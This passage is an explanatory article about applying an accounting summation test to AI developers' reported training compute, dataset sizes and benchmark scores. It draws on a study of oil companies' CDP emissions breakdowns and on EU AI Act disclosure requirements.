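# Do AI developers' reported figures add up? The summation test applied to compute, data and evaluation disclosures

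## What a summation test is, and the figures AI developers report

A summation test checks whether the reported parts of a quantity add up to its reported total. Suppose an AI developer reports using 10 million GPU-hours on a new model, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The report lists three stages: 7.4 million hours for pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text; 0.8 million for producing synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes; and 0.5 million for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that shapes how the model answers. These stages add up to 8.7 million hours, leaving 1.3 million unaccounted for.

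The mismatch means that the total and the stages cannot both be complete and correct accounts of the same work, but a reader cannot tell from it which is wrong or why. The developer may have left out a fourth stage, such as training runs that crashed. Someone may have typed 0.5 where the log had 1.8, or understated a stage on purpose. The total may come from a cloud bill and the stages from engineers' notes. A match would not have established that the figures were correct either, since a developer could double every figure in a report that adds up and it would still add up.

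Auditors call this kind of arithmetic check "recalculation", the term used in *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Garcia-Vega, Hoepner and colleagues (2023), in *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions*, applied it to the emissions figures that oil and gas producers voluntarily report to CDP, a non-profit disclosure system. AI developers also publish totals and their parts, so the same check can be applied to their figures.

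### Total, breakdown, gap and boundary

The total is the headline figure, here 10 million GPU-hours. A breakdown is a split of that total along one dimension. The invented developer used training stage, but it could also have split its hours by data centre or by month, and each breakdown would get a test of its own. The gap is what remains after subtraction:

gap = total − (part 1 + part 2 + … + part n)

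In the example, the gap is 1.3 million GPU-hours, or 13% of the total. A missing part would produce a positive gap. If the parts exceed the total, the gap is negative, and an omission from the breakdown cannot explain it. In that case, the total is too low, a part is too high, or the parts overlap and some hours are counted twice.

The tolerance is the largest gap that still counts as a pass. It has to be above zero because developers round their figures and estimate some of them. But rounding the figures for three stages to the nearest 0.1 million hours could not produce a gap of 1.3 million hours.

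The boundary is the rule for what a figure counts. A developer can honestly report either the final training run alone or all the research that led up to it, but the total and its parts may not match if the two follow different boundaries. If the 10 million hours cover every experiment and the three stages cover only the final model, the report will fail the test even if each number is accurate.

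### Mistakes, intentions and evidence

Sloppy reporting produces wrong figures by accident, while deliberate misreporting makes figures too high or too low on purpose. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US audit standard on fraud, also distinguishes fraud from error mainly by whether the action behind the misstatement was intentional. It also covers ledgers that do not reconcile with the account holding their total, an imbalance that may indicate fraud or an accounting slip.

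Much reporting falls between the two. The PCAOB describes managers who justify a misstatement to themselves as an aggressive reading of complicated rules. An AI developer that picks the narrowest defensible boundary is doing something similar. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) documents a milder case among embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it. Their test scores change with the wording of the instruction that accompanies the test, and most models' reported scores are above the median across plausible wordings. This can happen without anyone planning it, if a developer publishes the score from the wording that worked best during development. That score is real but higher than a user should expect.

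The summation test is an internal check, meaning that it uses only one reporter's own figures. Two related internal checks are the product check, which tests whether reported figures satisfy a known multiplication, and the granularity check (GRIM), which tests whether a reported average or percentage is arithmetically possible for the stated number of items. An external check compares a figure with evidence that the reporter does not control, such as a cloud provider's usage data or another laboratory's rerun of a test. The PCAOB generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company. Companies can also buy assurance, which is a third party's statement that it has checked the reported figures. The strength of that evidence depends on what the third party examined.

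### Training compute

A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training gradually adjusts, and its size is its parameter count. The text it learns from is divided into tokens, which are often fragments of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at this theoretical peak for a week, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In practice, chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that they achieve in training. At 40% utilisation, the A100 would perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the same week.

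The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover how developers should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. One method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

The other starts from the model. For dense language models, in which every parameter is used to process every token, compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If a developer publishes its parameters, tokens and compute, readers can therefore do a product check even without a breakdown.

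Experts and regulators disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% when they wrote in 2024, and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the teacher and the discarded branches of development, but exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society. One project could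 therefore have three quite different totals, each correct under its own definition.

### Dataset size and evaluation results

Developers usually give the size of a text dataset in tokens, and may break it down by source (web pages, books, computer code) or by language. The boundary problem also arises here, because developers can train a model on the same text many times. One of the European Commission's examples is a model trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or complete passes through the data, so its training used about 10 trillion tokens. Either figure is a fair answer to how much data went in, but only the larger one belongs in the compute formula.

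Evaluation results measure how well a model performs. A benchmark is a standard test made up of individual questions or tasks, called items, and the score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. When results include scores on separate subjects, their properly weighted average must equal the overall score. A granularity check tests whether a single score is possible given the number of items. For example, on a benchmark of 200 questions, each marked right or wrong, every possible score is a multiple of 0.5%, so a single run cannot produce 71.3%.

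### Which way a developer might shade each figure

The PCAOB lists an incentive or pressure to commit fraud among the conditions generally present when fraud occurs. Incentives prove nothing about a particular report, but readers can use them to decide which direction of error to check more closely.

Developers have a legal reason to report low figures for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. If the invented developer used Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at 30% utilisation, its stated total of 10 million GPU-hours would come to about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The 8.7 million hours in its stages would come to about 0.93 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is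 below it.

How worrying this is depends on the form the understatement takes. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most powerful models, treats under-reporting of planned compute as perhaps the least concerning of the obvious ways to evade a regulator, since few data centres can host such training and inspectors can find them. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who actually uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. Both are good reasons to worry less about a developer hiding a whole training run, but they are weaker when a developer trains openly and defines narrowly which compute counts towards its reported figure, because the chips are where everyone expects them to be and the model is no less capable.

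A low figure can also make a developer look efficient. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which put the direct development cost of its V3 model at under $6 million. They call this figure misleadingly low because it leaves out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had partly learned from. The figure could still be exactly right for the costs it includes.

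Developers could plausibly overstate their compute as well. Compute tracks spending, so a large figure suggests money, chips and ambition, which a company seeking investors may want to show. This motive is an inference from how fundraising works, and there is less evidence for it than for understatement.

Dataset figures can also be biased in either direction. A huge dataset sounds impressive, but copyright holders are suing over training data, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle one such case. The lawsuits give developers a reason to shrink the entry for books or fold it into a vaguer category, though they don't show that any developer has done so. A summation test would not detect tokens moved from one category to another, because the total stays the same.

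Developers nearly always have an incentive to report higher evaluation scores, because customers, investors and journalists use them to compare models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a common suspicion that developers choose training examples closely resembling the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, which has much the same effect as memorising those tasks. Developers can also raise their scores by choosing which ones to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that it let a few favoured companies test several versions in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by around 100 points. Each score published this way still accurately reflects the votes and is calculated correctly.

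(An exception is a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, where a developer may prefer a low score.)

Lower emissions make a company look better, so Garcia-Vega and colleagues could treat a total smaller than the sum of its parts as an error in the company's favour. A low compute total is harder to interpret because it helps a developer with a regulator but may hurt it with an investor, so a reader has to ask who the figure was for.

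### Voluntary and required disclosure

When disclosure is voluntary, the developer decides whether to publish a figure, what it covers and whether to break it down, and it can stop publishing the figure at any time. Wan and colleagues record that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute for the 2024 edition of the transparency index but not for the 2025 edition. Developers face no penalty for withholding figures, and one that expects an awkward question can avoid it by publishing less.

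A law can fix the boundary, set a deadline and punish false answers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking their obligations under the AI Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the transparency laws passed by California, New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as having companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and giving government bodies the power to verify it.

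A legal threshold for compute gives developers a reason to understate how much they used. Figures required by law are also not always public. Under the AI Act, much of a developer's technical documentation goes to regulators on request, and the European Commission keeps confidential what it obtains through its supervision, so only the regulator can add up the figures in those cases.

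## How the test was run on company emissions reports, and what it found

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a questionnaire about their environmental impact every year. According to CDP's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), 640 investors supported the request in 2025, up from 35 at the start, and they represent a quarter of all institutional assets worldwide. CDP scores companies on how comprehensive their answers are and makes the answers available, which allowed outsiders to test them. Other data providers and rating agencies rely on the same figures, as Garcia-Vega and colleagues point out, so errors can spread widely.

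Companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in three groups, called scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions from burning fuel in its plants and vehicles, from leaks, and from its industrial processes. Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, which for an oil company includes customers burning the fuel it sold. Emissions are given in metric tonnes of CO2 equivalent, which counts methane and other gases as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. Garcia-Vega and colleagues tested only Scope 1, which is a small share of the emissions an oil company is responsible for but the easiest to report.

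CDP gives companies five optional ways to split their Scope 1 total: by activity, business unit, facility, type of gas, and country or region. A Texas refinery's emissions might appear under refining in one breakdown, under the United States in another, and split into methane and CO2 in a third. If a company fills in all five, readers can run the summation test five times. CDP has since renumbered its form, but Scope 5's *Module 7*, a help page for emissions-accounting software, shows that it still includes the gas breakdown, as question 7.15.1.

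### How the researchers set up the test

Sergio Garcia-Vega, Andreas Hoepner, Joeri Rogelj and Frank Schiemann released their study as a preprint in May 2023. They examined 731 breakdowns of Scope 1 emissions that 33 oil and gas companies had given CDP between 2010 and 2019. The paper calls each breakdown a "report", so one company's answers for one year can contain several reports. The researchers ran the summation test, which they call Basic Bookkeeping, on each breakdown. They reasoned that any company with suitable software or an accurate spreadsheet should pass.

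Software does not quite guarantee a pass, however. *Climate Change Responses*, another Scope 5 help page, explains how to produce a breakdown of emissions by gas. The user opens a new report, filters for Scope 1, enters the first and last days of the reporting year, and picks the metric and unit. Someone who enters the wrong dates or forgets the filter will get a breakdown that the software has added up correctly but that does not match the company's total.

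The researchers also had to make several decisions before they could compare 33 companies over ten years. Some companies report by financial year and others by calendar year, so the researchers accepted either if it lasted 12 months. This doesn't affect the test if the total and its parts cover the same 12 months.

Their treatment of blanks has more effect on the results. They counted entries such as "null" and "n/a" as zero, so a company that gave figures for eleven countries and wrote "n/a" for a twelfth would fail if its emissions in the twelfth exceeded the tolerance. CDP's *climatechange guidance 2023* (2024) distinguishes zero from blank, at least for Scope 3, where entering 0 implies that the company has calculated the emissions and found none. Counting blanks as zero is a fair way to test whether a breakdown is complete, but some of the resulting failures may be omissions that the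 company had marked rather than arithmetic mistakes.

The researchers inferred the tolerance from how each company wrote its total. Some gave their emissions to three decimal places of a tonne, while others rounded to the nearest thousand or even million tonnes. The researchers assumed this coarser rounding for six companies: BP, Exxon Mobil, Marathon Oil, Occidental Petroleum, India's Oil & Natural Gas, and Total (now TotalEnergies). For the other 27, they went by the number of decimal places, a choice that matters a good deal for Shell.

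The paper illustrates the method with an unnamed company. The company reported total emissions of 24,531,046 tonnes, but the parts added up to 36,951,047. The gap of −12,420,001 tonnes is about half of the reported total, which is more than any reasonable tolerance would cover.

Anyone repeating the exercise should take the total and the parts from the same year's submission. CDP's *Restatements technical note* explains that companies can restate earlier totals, so an old breakdown may not match a corrected total.

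### How many breakdowns failed

Of the 731 breakdowns, 175 did not add up to the total, a failure rate of 23.9%. The rate varied with the type of breakdown:

| Breakdown | Number reported | Failed | Failure rate | Sum below total | Sum above total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | 56 | 21 | 37.5% | 18 | 3 |
| Type of gas | 208 | 60 | 28.8% | 42 | 18 |
| Activity | 74 | 19 | 25.7% | 12 | 7 |
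| Business unit | 183 | 43 | 23.5% | 29 | 14 |
| Country or region | 210 | 32 | 15.2% | 18 | 14 |
| All | 731 | 175 | 23.9% | 119 | 56 |

Few companies broke their emissions down by facility, and these breakdowns had the highest failure rate. This may be because a large oil company has many more sites than countries of operation, so it has more to leave out. In 18 of the 21 failures, the facilities added up to less than the total, which fits this explanation. Breakdowns by gas had the next highest failure rate, possibly because companies have to convert each gas into CO2 equivalent and sometimes use a different conversion factor from the one behind the total. The paper does not establish the cause of individual failures, so both explanations are guesses.

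The abstract leads with a higher figure, 38.9%, which is the share of companies that had at least one failed breakdown in an average year. Over the decade, the 33 companies made 248 yearly submissions containing at least one breakdown, and 96 of these (38.7%) contained a failure. Averaging the ten yearly rates gives 38.9%. The rate per company is higher than the rate per breakdown because companies reported about three breakdowns a year, and a company counted as failing if any one of them failed.

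If failures were independent, with a 24% chance on each breakdown, a company reporting three breakdowns would have at least one failure about 56% of the time. The actual share of companies with a failure is much lower because the failures were concentrated in certain companies.

In the paper's table for 2015, 14 of 27 companies had at least one failure, but only 23 of 81 breakdowns failed, or 28.4%. Accounting Today's *Corporate greenhouse gas numbers don't always add up*, a Bloomberg News story about the research, stated that more than half of the data the industry reported in 2015 contained anomalies, apparently confusing the share of companies with the share of breakdowns.

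The paper's text wrongly names 2010 as the worst year, with 46.2% of companies failing, although its table gives 51.9% for 2015. 2010 was slightly worse by the share of breakdowns that failed, which may explain the error. The best year was 2012, when 25.9% of companies failed. The failure rate did not fall steadily over the decade, and in 2019 it was 38.9%, the same as the decade's average.

Failure rates varied much more between companies than between years. Royal Dutch Shell (now Shell) failed on 27 of its 29 breakdowns, Thailand's PTT on 12 of 14, and Australia's Woodside Petroleum on 8 of 11. The seven companies with the highest failure rates reported 23% of the breakdowns and accounted for 58% of the failures. Five companies had no failures. They included TotalEnergies and Portugal's Galp Energia, which each reported 24 breakdowns, and China's CNOOC, which reported only four in ten years.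 Italy's Eni failed on ten of its 45 breakdowns, so it had more failures than CNOOC but also gave readers far more to check.

One company, Devon Energy, has a failure rate of 46.7% (14 out of 30) in the paper's main results but 45.2% in its table on assurance. Fourteen out of 31 would give 45.2%, and the main table marks Devon's facility breakdown as having failed a data filter, so the second figure may include a breakdown that the researchers dropped from the first. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but mismatches like this can easily go unnoticed when people update one table and not another.

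Accounting Today reported that about 30% of companies across all industries had mismatched data in at least one breakdown in a given year, against about 39% in oil and gas. The all-industry analysis also covered Scope 2 emissions, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but mismatches were clearly common outside oil and gas too.

### Which way the gaps ran

The researchers then ran a second test on the same figures, which asks only whether the total is at least as large as the sum of its parts:

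total ≥ part 1 + part 2 + … + part n

The researchers called it Acting in Good Faith. It rests on the precautionary principle, which the EU applies to investment benchmarks aligned with the Paris climate agreement. They say a company in doubt should err in the planet's favour. If a company has two conflicting figures for its emissions, it should therefore publish the higher one as its total. In 56 of the 731 breakdowns (7.7%), the parts added up to more than the total, so the company had published the lower figure. In an average year, 15.5% of companies did this at least once.

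The principle is a sensible rule for reporting under uncertainty, but the test is weak evidence of companies' intentions. Only about a third of the gaps, 56 of 175, favoured the companies. In the other 119 cases, the company published a total larger than the sum of its own breakdown, which a company trying to look clean would be unlikely to do.

Those 119 cases are not evidence of good faith either. Any part that a company leaves out pushes the sum below the total, whatever its motives. A company that listed only one of its twenty refineries would fail the bookkeeping test but pass the good-faith test. Because omissions skew the count, nobody knows what share of the gaps would run in the companies' favour if every company were honest, and a third might be more or less than that share.

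The test also assumes that if the parts add up to more than the total, the total is too low. The parts may instead be too high, a mistake that would gain the company nothing because investors mostly look at the total. Conversely, parts that add up to less than the total pass the test, but the gap could still suit the company. Leaving a refinery off the facility list might spare the company attention from neighbours or local officials while the global total stayed correct.

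Hoepner drew a much stronger conclusion in Accounting Today, saying that the companies "can't even add up the data" and that their net-zero targets were a public relations exercise. The first claim is fair. A company could have found most of these gaps in minutes, so either nobody checked or somebody checked and let the figures stand. But a company can be careless with an optional table and serious about cutting emissions, or the reverse. The study did not compare any total with an outside record, such as satellite measurements or filings with regulators, so it does not show whether the companies' emissions were higher or lower than they claimed.

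### How three companies explained their gaps

Accounting Today gave figures for gaps at three of the companies and asked each for an explanation. The figures below are in millions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

| Company and year | Breakdown | Total | Sum of parts | Gap | Gap as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Mobil, 2016 | Type of gas | 120 | 128 | −8 | 6.7% |
| Imperial Oil, 2014 | Business unit | 10.7 | 50.7 | −40 | 374% |
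| Shell, 2016 | Region | 70 | 70.6 | −0.6 | 0.9% |
| Shell, 2018 | Business unit | 71 | 70 | +1 | 1.4% |

Exxon's spokesman said that its total already included methane and other gases. The company had also listed those gases in a separate entry, and a footnote in its CDP report referred to this, so readers should not count them twice. If that is right, the total was correct and the parts overlapped. The explanation is plausible and fits the rest of Exxon's record, since only one of its 22 breakdowns failed and its other six gas breakdowns passed. Someone running the test on the numbers alone could not have known about the footnote. Even so, Exxon had filled in the table incorrectly, and anyone who downloaded the data without the notes would have inherited the error.

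Imperial Oil, a Canadian company, had by far the largest gap of the three. Its business units added up to nearly five times its total. The researchers suggested a typing error, which would fit the 40-million-tonne difference between the two figures, since mistyping the tens-of-millions digit could produce it. Imperial's spokeswoman declined to comment on research the company had not seen, but said that a third party verifies its emissions and that it reports them to regulators. This was Imperial's only failure in 16 breakdowns. It also counts as a failure of good faith, although an extra 40 million tonnes in a breakdown could hardly have helped the company.

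Shell had many more gaps, but they were far smaller. Its spokeswoman said that the CDP submission was fully consistent with Shell's published sustainability report, which notes that the numbers are rounded. Schiemann replied that rounding should produce regular mismatches, split equally between positive and negative, and the researchers had not found that. He is right across the whole sample, where 119 gaps were in one direction and 56 in the other.

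Shell's own failures, however, were close to the even split that Schiemann said rounding would produce. Of the 27, 15 had a sum above the total and 12 had a sum below it. Shell is also missing from the list of six companies that the researchers assumed had rounded to a large multiple of ten. If Shell entered a total such as 70,000,000 with no decimal places, their method would have treated it as accurate to about a tonne, and almost any rounding would then have produced a failure. That would fit with Shell failing on all ten of its gas breakdowns. TotalEnergies, which had no failures, was on the list and so was given a wider tolerance. Some of the contrast between the two companies may therefore come from the researchers' assumptions about rounding.

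Rounding the total to the nearest million tonnes could explain at most half a million of Shell's 0.6 million gap in 2016, but rounding in the regional figures could explain the rest. The paper does not show how Shell wrote each figure, so this cannot be confirmed. Shell is the paper's most striking example, but probably its least serious. The main finding holds without Shell, since 148 of the remaining 702 breakdowns (21%) failed.

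Shell's case also shows how easily readers can mistake the direction of a gap. Intelligize's *Shaky Accounting Calls Corporate Emissions Data Into Question*, a summary of the news story, described Shell as undercounting its emissions by about 1.5%. The gap closest to that size is from 2018, when Shell's total was higher than the sum of its parts.

CDP told Accounting Today that it encourages companies to give breakdowns within 5 percentage points of the overall figure. Under that allowance, both of Shell's gaps would pass, Exxon's would narrowly fail, and Imperial's would fail by a wide margin. The paper reports the number of gaps but not their sizes, so it is unclear how many of the 175 failures would remain.

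Simon Fischweicher, then head of corporations and supply chains for CDP North America, explained that the allowance covers small amounts of emissions that a breakdown by activity or division might not capture. This justifies accepting a sum slightly below the total, but not a sum above it. The allowance is also generous for a big company. For Exxon, 5% of the total is 6 million tonnes, more than half of what Imperial said it emitted in 2014.

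### Whether outside assurance made a difference

Shell and Imperial answered the criticism partly by saying that a third party had checked their emissions. Investors value such assurance, but Garcia-Vega and colleagues found no link between paying for it and producing breakdowns that add up.

CDP asks companies several questions about the assurance they have obtained. The researchers scored the answers, with lower scores for better assurance, and compared each company's average score with its failure rate. The correlation was 0.03, close to zero. It would have been clearly positive if good assurance prevented failures, because companies with poor scores would have failed more often. Finland's Neste shared the best score in the sample, 1.8, and failed on 47% of its breakdowns. The American company Noble Energy had one of the worst, 4.9, and never failed.

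The researchers also tried a simpler measure, recording only whether a company showed any sign of assurance in each year. In nine of the ten years, companies with assurance failed slightly more often than those without. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.44, but each is based on at most 27 companies, so they are poor evidence that assurance does harm. The main result, a correlation of 0.03 across 33 companies, is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from assurance.

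The finding concerns breakdowns, not totals. An assurer hired to check only a company's global Scope 1 figure has no particular reason to add up the regions. The total could then be more reliable than an unchecked one, even if the optional tables were prepared as carelessly as before. Garcia-Vega and colleagues conclude only that voluntary assurance does not yet effectively improve the breakdowns. They leave open whether compulsory reporting, with required assurance and fines for misreporting, would do better.

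## Finding AI disclosures that give both a total and its parts

Garcia-Vega and colleagues could compare 33 oil companies because all had filled in the same CDP form. AI developers have no equivalent public form. Their figures are scattered across documents they write for customers and researchers, notices that European and Californian law require, and a form that only regulators can ask to see in full.

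The summation test works only if a developer gives both a total and a complete breakdown, in reasonably precise figures. A total of "over 10 trillion tokens" is consistent with a very wide range of parts.

### Model cards and technical reports

Developers usually release a model with a model card, a document that describes the model and lists its test results. Some also publish a technical report, which is closer to a research paper and explains how they trained the model. Both are public, and developers largely decide what goes into them.

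A few AI disclosures give both a total and its parts. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 lists GPU-hours for each of the model's three sizes, along with a total. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from the same year, lists GPU-hours by stage of training, also with a total. For the leading models of 2026, outsiders usually lack even the total.

*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), published by Our World in Data, charts the training compute of notable models since 1950. Most of the figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI and can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. A shorter version, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), adds that half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers could not estimate their compute. None of the leading models has a figure directly from its developer.

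Outside estimates this rough cannot replace a missing total. Suppose a developer published compute figures for each stage that added up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had estimated the total at 10²⁵ FLOP. The stages would add up to three times the estimate, but the estimate could easily be wrong by that much.

Ritchie argues that companies could publish their compute by the end of the day, because they already track it for regulators. Publishing it would give readers a total they might use in a product check, but a summation test would also need the compute for each stage.

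Evaluation results are easier to find. Wan and colleagues report that companies tend to test their main models extensively and publish the scores, though often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. A summation test needs the scores for each subject, which only some developers give. A granularity check is possible more often, because benchmark creators normally publish the number of items.

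### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest survey of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company discloses a particular piece of information. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data and training compute were among the topics the companies disclosed least about.

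Part of that fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But several companies in both editions also lost points, including Amazon (2), Meta (29) and Mistral (37).

The Index's own figures illustrate the test. Wan and colleagues divide the 13 companies into a top group of three with an average of 78, a middle group of seven with an average of 36, and a bottom group of three with an average of 15. Weighting each average by the number of companies gives 40.8, while the paper's overall average is 40.69. Rounding the group averages could shift the result by up to half a point, so the figures pass. An unweighted average of the three groups would give 43 and wrongly suggest a failure. The abstract gives the overall average as 40 because it drops the decimals instead of rounding to 41.

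Nine of the indicators concern compute. One covers the compute for the final training run, and another covers all the compute used to build the model, including experiments. If a company discloses both, the first figure should never exceed the second. A third indicator covers how the company divides its compute among teams, which could supply a breakdown.

The Index's data indicators include total size, the mix of languages and the mix of domains, such as code or science. A developer that satisfied all three would have given a total and two breakdowns of at least part of it. But if the breakdowns are in percentages, readers can only check that they add up to 100%, and a developer that overstated its total token count would still pass. The indicators on data sources are less useful here because they cover only the five largest sources of each kind.

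Companies earn points on the Index for disclosing figures, so a high score doesn't establish that the figures are right. The Index is mainly useful here for showing where to look. IBM scored 95, so it can have missed at most a few indicators, and its report on Granite 3.3 is the obvious place to start. By contrast, xAI and Midjourney share no information about the data they used to build their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

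Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports behind the scores. Seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted their own. The Index's researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and DeepSeek, from what they could find. In a compiled report, a total and its parts may come from different sources and cover different things, so anyone testing one should check the original documents.

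Even a company's own report may give figures too imprecise for the summation test. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP, energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and carbon emissions of 2 to 300 tonnes. The compute figure is precise enough to test, but the upper limit for carbon is 150 times the lower one, so almost any breakdown of emissions would fit the range.

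The AI developers that disclose most are atypical. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses score around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build a model, including data and compute. A researcher who repeated the CDP study on AI developers would therefore be testing mostly IBM and a few similar companies. The failure rate would be weak evidence about the developers of the most widely used models, and it could embarrass the companies that had been most open.

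### The EU's public summaries of training data

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

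The summaries follow a mandatory template, which makes them resemble the CDP form, but they give the amount of text, images, audio or video only in ranges too wide to add up usefully. The template also lists data sources, including public datasets, scraped websites and synthetic data, but the FAQ mentions sizes only for types of content, not for sources. For scraped websites, a developer has to list only the top 10% of domains, or fewer if it is a small company, so even a full answer would be an incomplete breakdown.

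Readers can also misjudge which training data a summary covers. When a developer modifies an existing model, the new summary may cover only the additional training data, so a reader who wants the total has to combine it with the original model's summary. Developers must also update a summary every six months if they have trained the model further on new data, or sooner if the change is significant, so a total from one version may not match parts from another.

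Many summaries contain less than the template requires. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports on an August 2026 search by a research group in Dublin, which found 39 summaries and thought that another 20 models should have had one. One summary can cover several models, so these counts can't be added to get a compliance rate. The group graded 38 of the summaries, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. These grades are newer than the December 2025 Index but cover only one type of document.

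No developer named the websites it scraped. Most said they used well-known collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version. Anyone who knew the version could look up how much text it contained. Google published one document for a whole family of models despite significant differences in how it trained them, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The group accepts that this might be legal if Sol was built on Luna. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

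### The EU's confidential documentation form

Regulators can obtain much better figures through the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign fill in the form and keep it up to date, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sees the answers only if it requests them. National authorities must request them through the AI Office, and both must keep the information confidential.

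The form has these numeric fields for a model's size, data and training:

| Field | Precision for the AI Office | Precision for national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Data points for training, testing and validation | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Training time | Wall-clock days and hardware days, one significant figure each | One of four ranges, such as 1 to 3 months |
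| Training compute, in FLOP | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training energy, in megawatt-hours | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |
| Compute for a set task with the finished model | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

Wall-clock days measure the length of the training period, and a hardware day is one chip running for one day, or 24 GPU-hours. Companies that build products on the model receive part of the form without asking, but the only figure they get from this table is the range for parameters.

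The form has the fullest set of figures in any of these channels, but it does not allow a summation test. It includes totals for compute and energy but not their parts. Developers describe the stages of training in a field with a recommended length of 400 words, and they do not have to give the compute for each stage. For data, the form has separate numbers for training, testing and validation but no total. Hardware days may be split by type of chip, also without a total.

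The AI Office could still do several product checks. For example, the form's sample entries include 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips, 200,000 days on H100 chips and 100 megawatt-hours of energy. These samples illustrate separate fields and are not meant to describe one model. If a developer did submit them together, the chips would have run for a total of 14.4 million hours at an average of 7 watts each. These chips are rated at 400 to 700 watts, so at least one entry would have to be badly wrong.

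A check on compute would be looser. The sample entry for compute is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the chips would need 86% utilisation to perform that many operations in the stated time. This is implausibly high, but the developer only has to give hardware days to one significant figure. Rounding alone would allow any utilisation from 72% to 108%, although it can't exceed 100%. The problem is worst for numbers beginning with 1, since "100,000 hardware days" could mean anything from 95,000 to 150,000.

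National authorities would find this even harder because they receive compute only as an order of magnitude, so 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could both appear as 10²⁵. The AI Office may also request only the items strictly necessary for its task. If it asks for compute but not hardware days and energy, it will have nothing to check the compute figure against.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is the same as for a missing public summary.

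### What California, New York and the OECD ask for

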